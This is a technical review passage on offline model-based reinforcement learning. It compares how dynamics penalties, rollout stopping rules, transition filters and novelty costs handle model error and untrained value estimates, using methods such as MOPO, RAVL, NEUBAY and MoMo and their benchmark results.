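The corridor shows how this could happen. Suppose the step into room 4 carries a penalty $p$, and the network's value for room 4 is still 5% above its value for room 3. Each update then replaces $x$, the value of moving right from room 3, with $1.0395x - p$. This value falls if $x$ is below $p/0.0395$ and grows without limit if $x$ is above it. When $x$ starts at 118.8, a penalty of 5 stops the growth but a penalty of 4 doesn't. The model's prediction is exactly right in both cases, so the penalty helps without correcting any model error.

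It is harder to establish whether this is mostly what happens on D4RL. The collapse proves that short rollouts can ruin training even when the model has no error. But switching to the true dynamics also removed the penalty, so we can't conclude that a better model is harmful. On Walker2d medium-expert, the procedure also failed in the learned model without a penalty, so the missing penalty is the more likely cause there.

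A more direct test would use the true dynamics for the rollouts but keep a penalty from a separately trained ensemble. If scores recovered, the penalty would have to help in some way other than avoiding model errors. Their comparisons don't include this combination.

They also compared the rewards in imagined rollouts with those under the true dynamics. If false rewards had caused the explosion, the imagined rewards would have had to average $10^8$ per step to produce a value of $10^{10}$ at $\gamma = 0.99$.

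| Dataset | Average reward in the model | Average reward under the true dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 4.89 | 5.01 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 2.37 | 2.44 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 3.96 | 3.96 |

An average reward of 4 supports a value of about 400, so false rewards can't have caused the explosion, but false next states could have. A bad prediction on the last step can put the robot in a physically impossible position, where the value function has never trained. *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and Imani, 2020) had already argued that updating the values of real states towards those of simulated states can mislead the policy, and its experiments supported this. Model error and untrained values can therefore cause the same failure together, so a penalty that prevents it is not working purely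 by accident.

An explosion of this size would also hide smaller problems. Exploitation that lowers the policy's score by 10 or 20 points could still matter once the explosion is stopped, but average rewards from an unpenalised run aren't enough to tell whether it does.

The weakest evidence is the correlation between MOPO's penalty and the variance of RAVL's value functions. The Pearson correlation is 0.49 on Hopper medium-replay, 0.43 on Walker2d medium-expert and 0.27 on HalfCheetah medium, so one accounts for 7% to 24% of the variation in the other. Sims and colleagues suggest that both rise with distance from the dataset. If so, RAVL may equally owe some of its success to accidentally avoiding model errors. Lu and colleagues found slightly stronger correlations between the ensemble standard deviation and true model error. The datasets and uncertainty estimates differ, but the comparison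 gives no reason to think that dynamics penalties track untrained values better than they track model error.

There is good evidence that something has to control untrained values when rollouts are short, and that a dynamics penalty can do this. The claim that such penalties mostly do this rests largely on RAVL's scores, and it may hold only for these benchmarks. Sims and colleagues say that edge-of-reach effects dominate because dynamics models for the main offline benchmarks are already highly accurate. Elsewhere, edge-of-reach effects and model error could occur together, and they suggest combining RAVL with a dynamics penalty.

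In RAVL's image-based tests, where the agent plans in a learned latent state, keeping the dynamics penalty gave better results than removing it. With both the penalty and its value ensemble, RAVL averaged 37.6 over eight datasets, compared with 35.5 for the same latent-model method without the ensemble. This gain is small given the variation between runs.

### Perfect and imperfect models in later work

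Model error seems to matter more on other tasks. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) ran MBPO online on 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a benchmark that uses the same physics engine as the D4RL robots. On six of them, MBPO never improved on a random policy, while soft actor-critic without a model learned normally.

The models predicted poorly even on their own training data. On the hopper tasks among these six, the prediction error was larger in magnitude than the quantity being predicted, and on the others it was more than 25% as large. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil then gave MBPO perfect one-step rollouts on six selected tasks. The policy now improved where it had failed completely with a learned model, but on four of the six tasks MBPO still didn't consistently learn faster than soft actor-critic.

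A perfect model was again not enough, though probably for a different reason. An online agent can visit an overrated state and learn its actual value. MBPO's value estimates were also far too low on several of the failed tasks, though much less so with the perfect model. Periodically resetting the policy and value networks helped on some tasks, which suggests that the networks had partly lost their ability to learn.

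*Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also used true dynamics, but for value expansion, in which the model supplies several steps of the value function's target. The agent learned about as fast with the learned model as with the true one. An extended version, *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (2024), found the same pattern with discrete states and actions. Both versions say that methods which train on imagined data, as MBPO does, "clearly benefit from a perfect model". Sims and colleagues found the opposite offline, and Barkley and Fridovich-Keil's results only partly support the claim.

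The clearest confirmation in offline reinforcement learning comes from Ni and colleagues, whose agent trains in learned models without a reward penalty. When they shortened its rollouts sharply, its score fell to 5 or below on 16 datasets, and its value estimates rose far above the returns it earned. Shorter rollouts should have helped if accumulated model error were the main problem. Untrained value estimates at the end of each rollout explain the failure better, because they carry more weight when the rollout is short.

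Dynamics penalties can still help when rollouts are long. On Hopper medium, adding one to the long-rollout agent nearly doubled its score, as described earlier. Long rollouts reduce the weight of the final value estimate, so at least some of that gain probably came from avoiding model errors.

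## Stopping rollouts, filtering data and planning with the same signals

Long rollouts make an agent less dependent on untrained values, but they also give the model more chances to be wrong. To manage this, the agent can stop each rollout when a warning signal gets too high. It can also use the signal to discard individual imagined transitions, steer a planner, or decide where to collect new data.

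### What a wrong signal costs

In the table, $u(s,a)$ is any warning signal, $c$ is a cutoff and $w$ is a weight.

| Use | Rule | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the rollout | End it at the first step where $u > c$ | The rest of the rollout, and more reliance on the value at the cut | Training on the wrong step and on whatever follows it |
| Filter the data | Drop each transition where $u > c$ | One useful transition | Training on one wrong transition |
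| Add a cost in a planner | Pick the actions with the lowest task cost plus $w\sum_t u$ | A detour or a missed goal | A real action chosen on a wrong prediction |
| Explore | Add $w\,u$ to the reward | Real steps spent where there is little to learn | A gap in the data that stays open |

The effect of a warning in case C, which is unvisited but correctly predicted, depends heavily on how the warning is used. An explorer that goes there loses a few steps but learns that the model was right, while an offline agent that ends its rollouts there never learns this.

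A cutoff for stopping rollouts or filtering data works if the signal ranks transitions correctly near the cutoff, while a penalty also needs the signal to be the right size. Suppose disagreement is 17 times too small everywhere, roughly the shortfall that Singh's figures imply for the walking robot at 100 steps. A penalty would then be 17 times too weak, but a cutoff set at a quantile of the disagreement in the dataset would shrink by the same factor and still stop the same rollouts.

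A cutoff has the drawback of ignoring how large the warning signal is. States just below the cutoff carry no penalty, so a policy can exploit any model error there and still receive the full imagined reward.

### The objection to pessimism

The most thorough case for stopping instead of penalising comes from NEUBAY, the penalty-free method of Ni and colleagues. Many dynamics models fit a fixed dataset about equally well and differ only where it has no data. A pessimistic agent prepares for the worst of these models, and a reward penalty is a softened version of the same idea. A Bayesian agent maximises its average return over them:

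$$\max_\pi \min_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \eta_m[\pi] \qquad \text{against} \qquad \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{m \sim P}\big[\eta_m[\pi]\big]$$

Here $\eta_m[\pi]$ is the policy's return in model $m$, $\mathcal M$ is the set of models that fit the data, and $P$ is the posterior, a distribution over models weighted by how plausible each one is given the data. If an untried action is excellent in nine models and poor in the tenth, the pessimistic agent judges it by the tenth.

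In the slot-machine example, the first machine, the only one in the data, pays 1 with probability 0.5. Suppose the ensemble's disagreement is 0.03 for the first machine and 0.3 for the second. The second machine's penalty is then $0.27\lambda$ larger per play. Since the second machine can pay at most 0.5 more per play on average, the agent will choose the first machine for any $\lambda$ above about 1.85, whatever the second one pays.

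An unpenalised agent could play the second machine ten times and then commit to the better one. The agent would earn 100 instead of 50 if the second machine always pays, and about 45 if it never pays.

This is a good argument when a bad trial wastes one play. It is much weaker for a robot that might fall down the stairs, and Ni and colleagues themselves suggest bringing penalties back in safety-critical settings. The spread of predictions for the unseen machine also comes from how the networks were initialised and trained, not from evidence about that machine, so the agent is averaging over fairly arbitrary guesses.

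A Bayesian method can also be pessimistic. Lin and colleagues weight each of their selected models in proportion to $e^{-q_i/b}$, where $q_i$ is the future value that model $i$ predicts and $b$ sets the strength of the pessimism. With predictions of 50 and 60 and $b = 10$, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The agent then uses the weighted average of 52.7, which is between the worst case of 50 and the unweighted average of 55.

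### How NEUBAY trains

1. Train 100 dynamics models on the dataset and treat them as equally likely draws from the posterior.
2. Pick a logged state, together with the episode's history up to that point, and pick one model at random.
3. Let the policy act in that model until the episode ends or the ensemble's disagreement exceeds a cutoff.
4. Train a policy and a value function, both with memory, on a mixture of logged and imagined data. Then return to step 2.

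MOPO draws a new model at every imagined step, while NEUBAY keeps the same one for the whole rollout. Each model then represents one possible environment, like one possible slot machine. The policy can learn to use the early steps of the rollout to identify which model it is in and adjust. After deployment, it adjusts to the real environment in the same way, using its memory without further training.

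The models use layer normalisation, which rescales the network's internal features to a fixed length, to keep long rollouts stable. If there are $k$ features and $W$ is the matrix of output weights, one step can change the predicted state by at most $\sqrt{k}\,\lVert W\rVert$, so the total change grows at most linearly with the number of steps. Predictions within this bound can still be wrong. Without layer normalisation, predicted states on one HalfCheetah dataset blew up after about ten steps.

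The cutoff is a quantile $\zeta$ of the disagreement over all logged states and actions. At the default of $\zeta = 1.0$, the cutoff is the largest disagreement in the dataset. The table shows the rule applied to the invented cases, where A, B and E again make up the dataset of 10,014 transitions.

| Case | Disagreement | $\zeta = 0.99$ (cutoff 0.02) | $\zeta = 0.999$ (cutoff 0.4) | $\zeta = 1.0$ (cutoff 2.0) |
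|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: noisy but well learned | 0.02 | Continue | Continue | Continue |
| B: rarely seen, wrong and harmful | 0.4 | Stop | Continue | Continue |
| C: never seen but correctly predicted | 0.05 | Stop | Continue | Continue |
| D: never seen, wrong and harmful | 0.05 | Stop | Continue | Continue |
| E: wrong only in a quantity that affects no reward | 2.0 | Stop | Stop | Continue |

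The default never stops a rollout at a logged state and action, however wrong the model is there, and it lets through both harmful cases, B and D. It gave the best results even though it looks like a very poor detector of model errors.

### Why longer rollouts reduce overestimation

The explanation lies in what happens at the cut. When NEUBAY stops a rollout, it uses the learned value function to estimate everything that would have followed. Over a rollout of $H$ steps, the value of the first state and action comes from

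$$\hat r_0 + \gamma \hat r_1 + \cdots + \gamma^{H-1}\hat r_{H-1} + \gamma^H Q(s_H, a_H)$$

The last term is the least reliable, because $s_H$ may be an edge-of-reach state. It also tends to be too high, since the policy favours actions with overestimated values. Its weight, $\gamma^H$, shrinks as the rollout gets longer.

Longer rollouts add more imagined rewards, each with its own error. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$, the final value is 100 too high and every imagined reward is 0.05 too high.

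| Rollout length | Weight of the final value | Overestimate from the final value | Overestimate from the rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 95 | 0.2 | 95 |
| 64 | 0.53 | 53 | 2.4 | 55 |
| 256 | 0.08 | 7.6 | 4.6 | 12.2 |
| 512 | 0.006 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 5.6 |

If the final value were only 1 too high, the order would reverse, with a total error of 1.2 after 5 steps and 4.7 after 256. Long rollouts are therefore worth their extra model error only when nothing else limits the error in the final value. Assuming a constant reward error also understates the error of long rollouts, because real errors tend to compound.

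### The threshold study

Ni and colleagues tested four cutoffs with the other settings fixed. The Adroit tasks use a simulated robot hand. The last two rows exclude datasets on which NEUBAY scored zero.

| Benchmark | $\zeta = 1.0$ | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion, 12 datasets | 80.1 | 69.6 | 45.1 | 22.5 |
| NeoRL locomotion, 9 datasets | 64.7 | 58.8 | 36.3 | 16.7 |
| Adroit, 3 datasets | 42.2 | 17.8 | 16.0 | 1.9 |
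| AntMaze, 4 datasets | 43.2 | 35.8 | 38.4 | 32.7 |

A small change in the quantile matters so much because the agent applies the cutoff at every step. If the disagreement at each imagined step were drawn independently from the same distribution as in the logged data, a rollout would last 10 steps on average at $\zeta = 0.9$, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. Actual rollouts should be shorter because the policy moves into less familiar states.

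At the default cutoff, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps in 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, so a quarter of the rollouts ran at least that long. NEUBAY uses uncertainty to determine how long a rollout can run. Earlier methods also stopped rollouts at high uncertainty, but they did so to keep rollouts short, and Ni and colleagues list caps of 5, 10 and 16 steps for several of them.

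The comparison favours the default, because Ni and colleagues tuned the other settings for $\zeta = 1.0$. But a fall from 80.1 to 22.5 is hard to attribute to tuning, and the inflated value estimates at the stricter cutoffs fit the explanation.

Long rollouts can also be combined with penalties. Ni and colleagues discuss ADM-v2, a concurrent method that runs imagined episodes to their full length and penalises uncertainty. Long rollouts helped most when the penalty was strong, and very long ones could do harm when it was light.

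### Where conservative methods still win

NEUBAY had the best average score on seven of 33 datasets, and three of those leads were statistically significant. On Walker2d medium it scored 106.4, up from a previous best of 95.5, although the standard deviation between runs was 23.0. On pen-cloned, a pen-turning task for the robot hand, it scored 91.3, up from a previous best of 74.1.

On average it scores lower than the best conservative model-based method on every benchmark, with 64.7 against 73.3 on NeoRL, 21.1 against 28.1 on all six Adroit datasets, and 28.8 against 64.9 on all six AntMaze datasets.

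How well NEUBAY does seems to depend mainly on how much the data covers. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and on 5 of 7 with medium quality and moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with medium quality and narrow coverage. On Hopper medium, one of its worst failures, it scored 54.2, against 110.8 for the best conservative method.

The slot-machine argument explains only part of this. When Ni and colleagues removed the agent's memory, so it could no longer adapt during an episode, the average score fell only from 80.1 to 75.8 on D4RL locomotion and rose from 64.7 to 66.8 on NeoRL. Memory was essential in the mazes, where removing it cut the score from 43.2 to 1.3. For the walking and running robots, long rollouts appear to matter far more than adaptation.

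NEUBAY also involves caution and tuning. Ni and colleagues recommend that logged data make up 50% to 95% of the training mixture, compared with 5% in MOPO, and they describe a large share as a soft way of limiting trust in the model. They chose this share and one learning rate separately for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment, which an offline agent can't do.

### Stopping early with a density model

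Srinivasan and Knottenbelt (2024), in *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Anti-Exploration*, get good results from much stricter stopping. Anti-exploration turns curiosity around by subtracting a novelty bonus instead of adding one. Their method, MoMo, measures novelty with a density model, a network $f$ that maps each state and action to a list of numbers and compares it with a fixed target $t$:

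$$M(s,a) = e^{-\lambda \lVert f(s,a) - t\rVert^2}$$

A value of 1 means fully familiar, and values near 0 mean novel. Training raises $M$ for logged states and actions and lowers it for random actions in logged states. MoMo then uses $M$ three times:

- The policy maximises $Q(s,a) + \log M(s,a)$, which keeps it near the logged actions.
- The value function learns from the target $r + \gamma\,[\,Q(s',a') + \log M(s',a')\,]$.
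- A rollout stops when the product of $M$ over its steps falls below 0.95, or 0.98 on Adroit.

Because the product multiplies $M$ across steps, small shortfalls below 1 accumulate. If every step has $M = 0.99$, the rollout stops at the sixth step, and with $M = 0.999$ it lasts until the 52nd. A single step with $M = 0.9$ ends it immediately.

The penalty in the value target applies to the next state and action, so, unlike MOPO's penalty, it can directly lower an untrained value at the end of a rollout.

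MoMo averaged 80.9 on the twelve D4RL locomotion datasets with a single dynamics model and the same settings throughout, while the version without a dynamics model averaged 73.1. Removing the penalty from the value target lowered the model-based average to 70.7, so stopping rollouts early and keeping the policy near the data were not enough by themselves.

Looser stopping made MoMo worse, the opposite of NEUBAY's result. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt lowered the cutoff in steps from 0.95 to 0.80 on the medium-replay and medium-expert datasets, and performance fell throughout. The results probably differ because of what each method does when it stops a rollout. MoMo does not estimate a value beyond that point, so stopping early loses only some imagined data, while NEUBAY falls back on an unpenalised value function.

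MoMo's training never explicitly lowers $M$ in unfamiliar states, because the random actions it uses are all paired with logged states. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt acknowledge that the network extrapolates poorly in unfamiliar states and give this as the reason for stopping rollouts, but the stopping rule relies on the same network.

### Filtering single transitions

Stopping throws away everything after the first alarm. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *When to Trust Your Data*, instead let each rollout finish and then remove the transitions that start too far from real experience. Their filter for MBPO drops an imagined transition when

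$$\min_{(s^*,a^*) \in D} \lVert (s,a) - (s^*,a^*) \rVert \ge \epsilon$$

where $D$ holds the real transitions collected so far. A transition in the middle of a rollout can go while later ones stay. This makes sense because value learning uses each transition separately. If a rollout makes an impossible jump and lands in familiar territory, the steps from there on may still be accurate.

The cutoff $\epsilon$ can be fixed or follow a schedule. In the scheduled version, the agent keeps only the first step of each rollout in the first episode and every step in the last, with a linear increase in between as the model improves. A fast approximate search finds the nearest real state.

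In practice, Li and colleagues compare only states, not actions. The first step of a rollout starts from a real state, so its distance is zero and the filter always keeps it, even if the policy picks an action that nobody has taken there. An online agent can correct the mistake by taking that action in the real environment, but an offline agent can't, so this would be a serious gap in offline learning.

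Filtering can also create edge-of-reach states. Suppose a transition leads from a familiar state to a distant one. The filter keeps this transition but drops the ones that start in the distant state. The kept transition's target then uses the distant state's value, but the transitions that would have trained that value are gone.

With longer rollouts and the filter, MBPO needed fewer real steps on a pole-balancing task, over ten runs, and on Walker2d and HalfCheetah, with one run each. The filter also worked without an ensemble. This evidence is weak because one run per robot can't distinguish a modest gain from chance, and the results are shown only as learning curves, without a table of scores.

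### A novelty cost in a planner

A planner can use a warning signal when it chooses an action, without retraining a policy. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) adds such a signal as a penalty when planning with DINO-WM, a world model that predicts the features a pretrained image network would extract from future camera images. The signal is the reconstruction error $L_r$ of an autoencoder trained on the same images as the world model. The autoencoder should reconstruct familiar features well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a high $L_r$ serves as the warning.

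The planner draws many action sequences at random, imagines the outcome of each, and gives it the cost

$$L = L_g + w\sum_i L_r(z_i)$$

where $L_g$ is the distance between the final predicted features and those of a goal image, and $z_i$ are the predicted features after each action. It keeps the cheapest sequences, draws new ones around them, and repeats.

A simulated robot arm had to push small particles or a rope, or move a cloth, into a goal arrangement. The training sets were deliberately small. For example, the cloth set had 100 sequences of 5 frames. Each score is the distance between the final and goal arrangements, averaged over five scenes, so lower is better.

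| Task | $w = 0$ (plain DINO-WM) | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 0.391 | 0.422 | 0.362 | 0.366 | 0.388 |
| Rope | 1.394 | 1.014 | 1.146 | 1.168 | 1.297 |
| Cloth | 9.228 | 7.401 | 5.372 | 8.246 | 6.109 |

The paper's main comparison uses the best weight for each task. A single weight of 0.25 would still have reduced the distance by 7% for the particles, 18% for the rope and 42% for the cloth. The cloth scores go up and down as the weight rises, but much of this variation could be chance, since there are only five scenes and no error bars. The rope and cloth results are encouraging, but the particle result could easily be noise.

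The cost measures whether a predicted state looks familiar, not whether the prediction is right. Berger and colleagues found that predictions in another latent model tend to drift back towards familiar states even when the real environment does not. An autoencoder would reconstruct those states well, so its reconstruction error would not reveal the mistake.

### Exploring and filtering with one signal

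An online agent can use disagreement both to seek out unfamiliar states and to protect its policy from them. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues) combines the two uses in an agent based on DreamerV3. Several small networks predict the encoded form of the next image, and the variance of their predictions is the signal $u$. The imagined reward becomes $r + w\,u$, which sends the agent towards states where the networks disagree.

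The filter then removes the imagined rollouts that go too far:

1. For each step $t$ of a rollout, keep a running mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of the disagreement at that step.
2. Flag a state if its disagreement exceeds $\mu_t + \beta\sigma_t$.
3. Discard the whole rollout if the share of flagged states reaches a set limit.

Disagreement normally rises as a rollout gets longer, so separate statistics are kept for each step. The rollout stops only when a certain share of its states are flagged, which lets it continue through a short run of uncertain states, where an exploring agent has the most to learn.

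The agent learned to drive on a highway in CARLA, a driving simulator. After 100,000 training steps, it earned an average reward of 476, compared with 375 for DreamerV3 and 413 for the best of the other methods. It drove 502 metres per episode, compared with 391 for DreamerV3, but its crash intensity was worse, at 3,064 compared with 2,449. If crash intensity is a total for the episode, the two agents had about the same crash intensity per metre.

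The filter's cutoff is relative to the agent's recent rollouts. If disagreement followed a Gaussian distribution, $\beta = 2$ would flag about 2.3% of states however accurate the model was. Early in training, when most rollouts may be unreliable, the filter would still keep most of them. NEUBAY avoids this problem by setting its cutoff from logged data, so the cutoff does not change when the imagined rollouts get worse.
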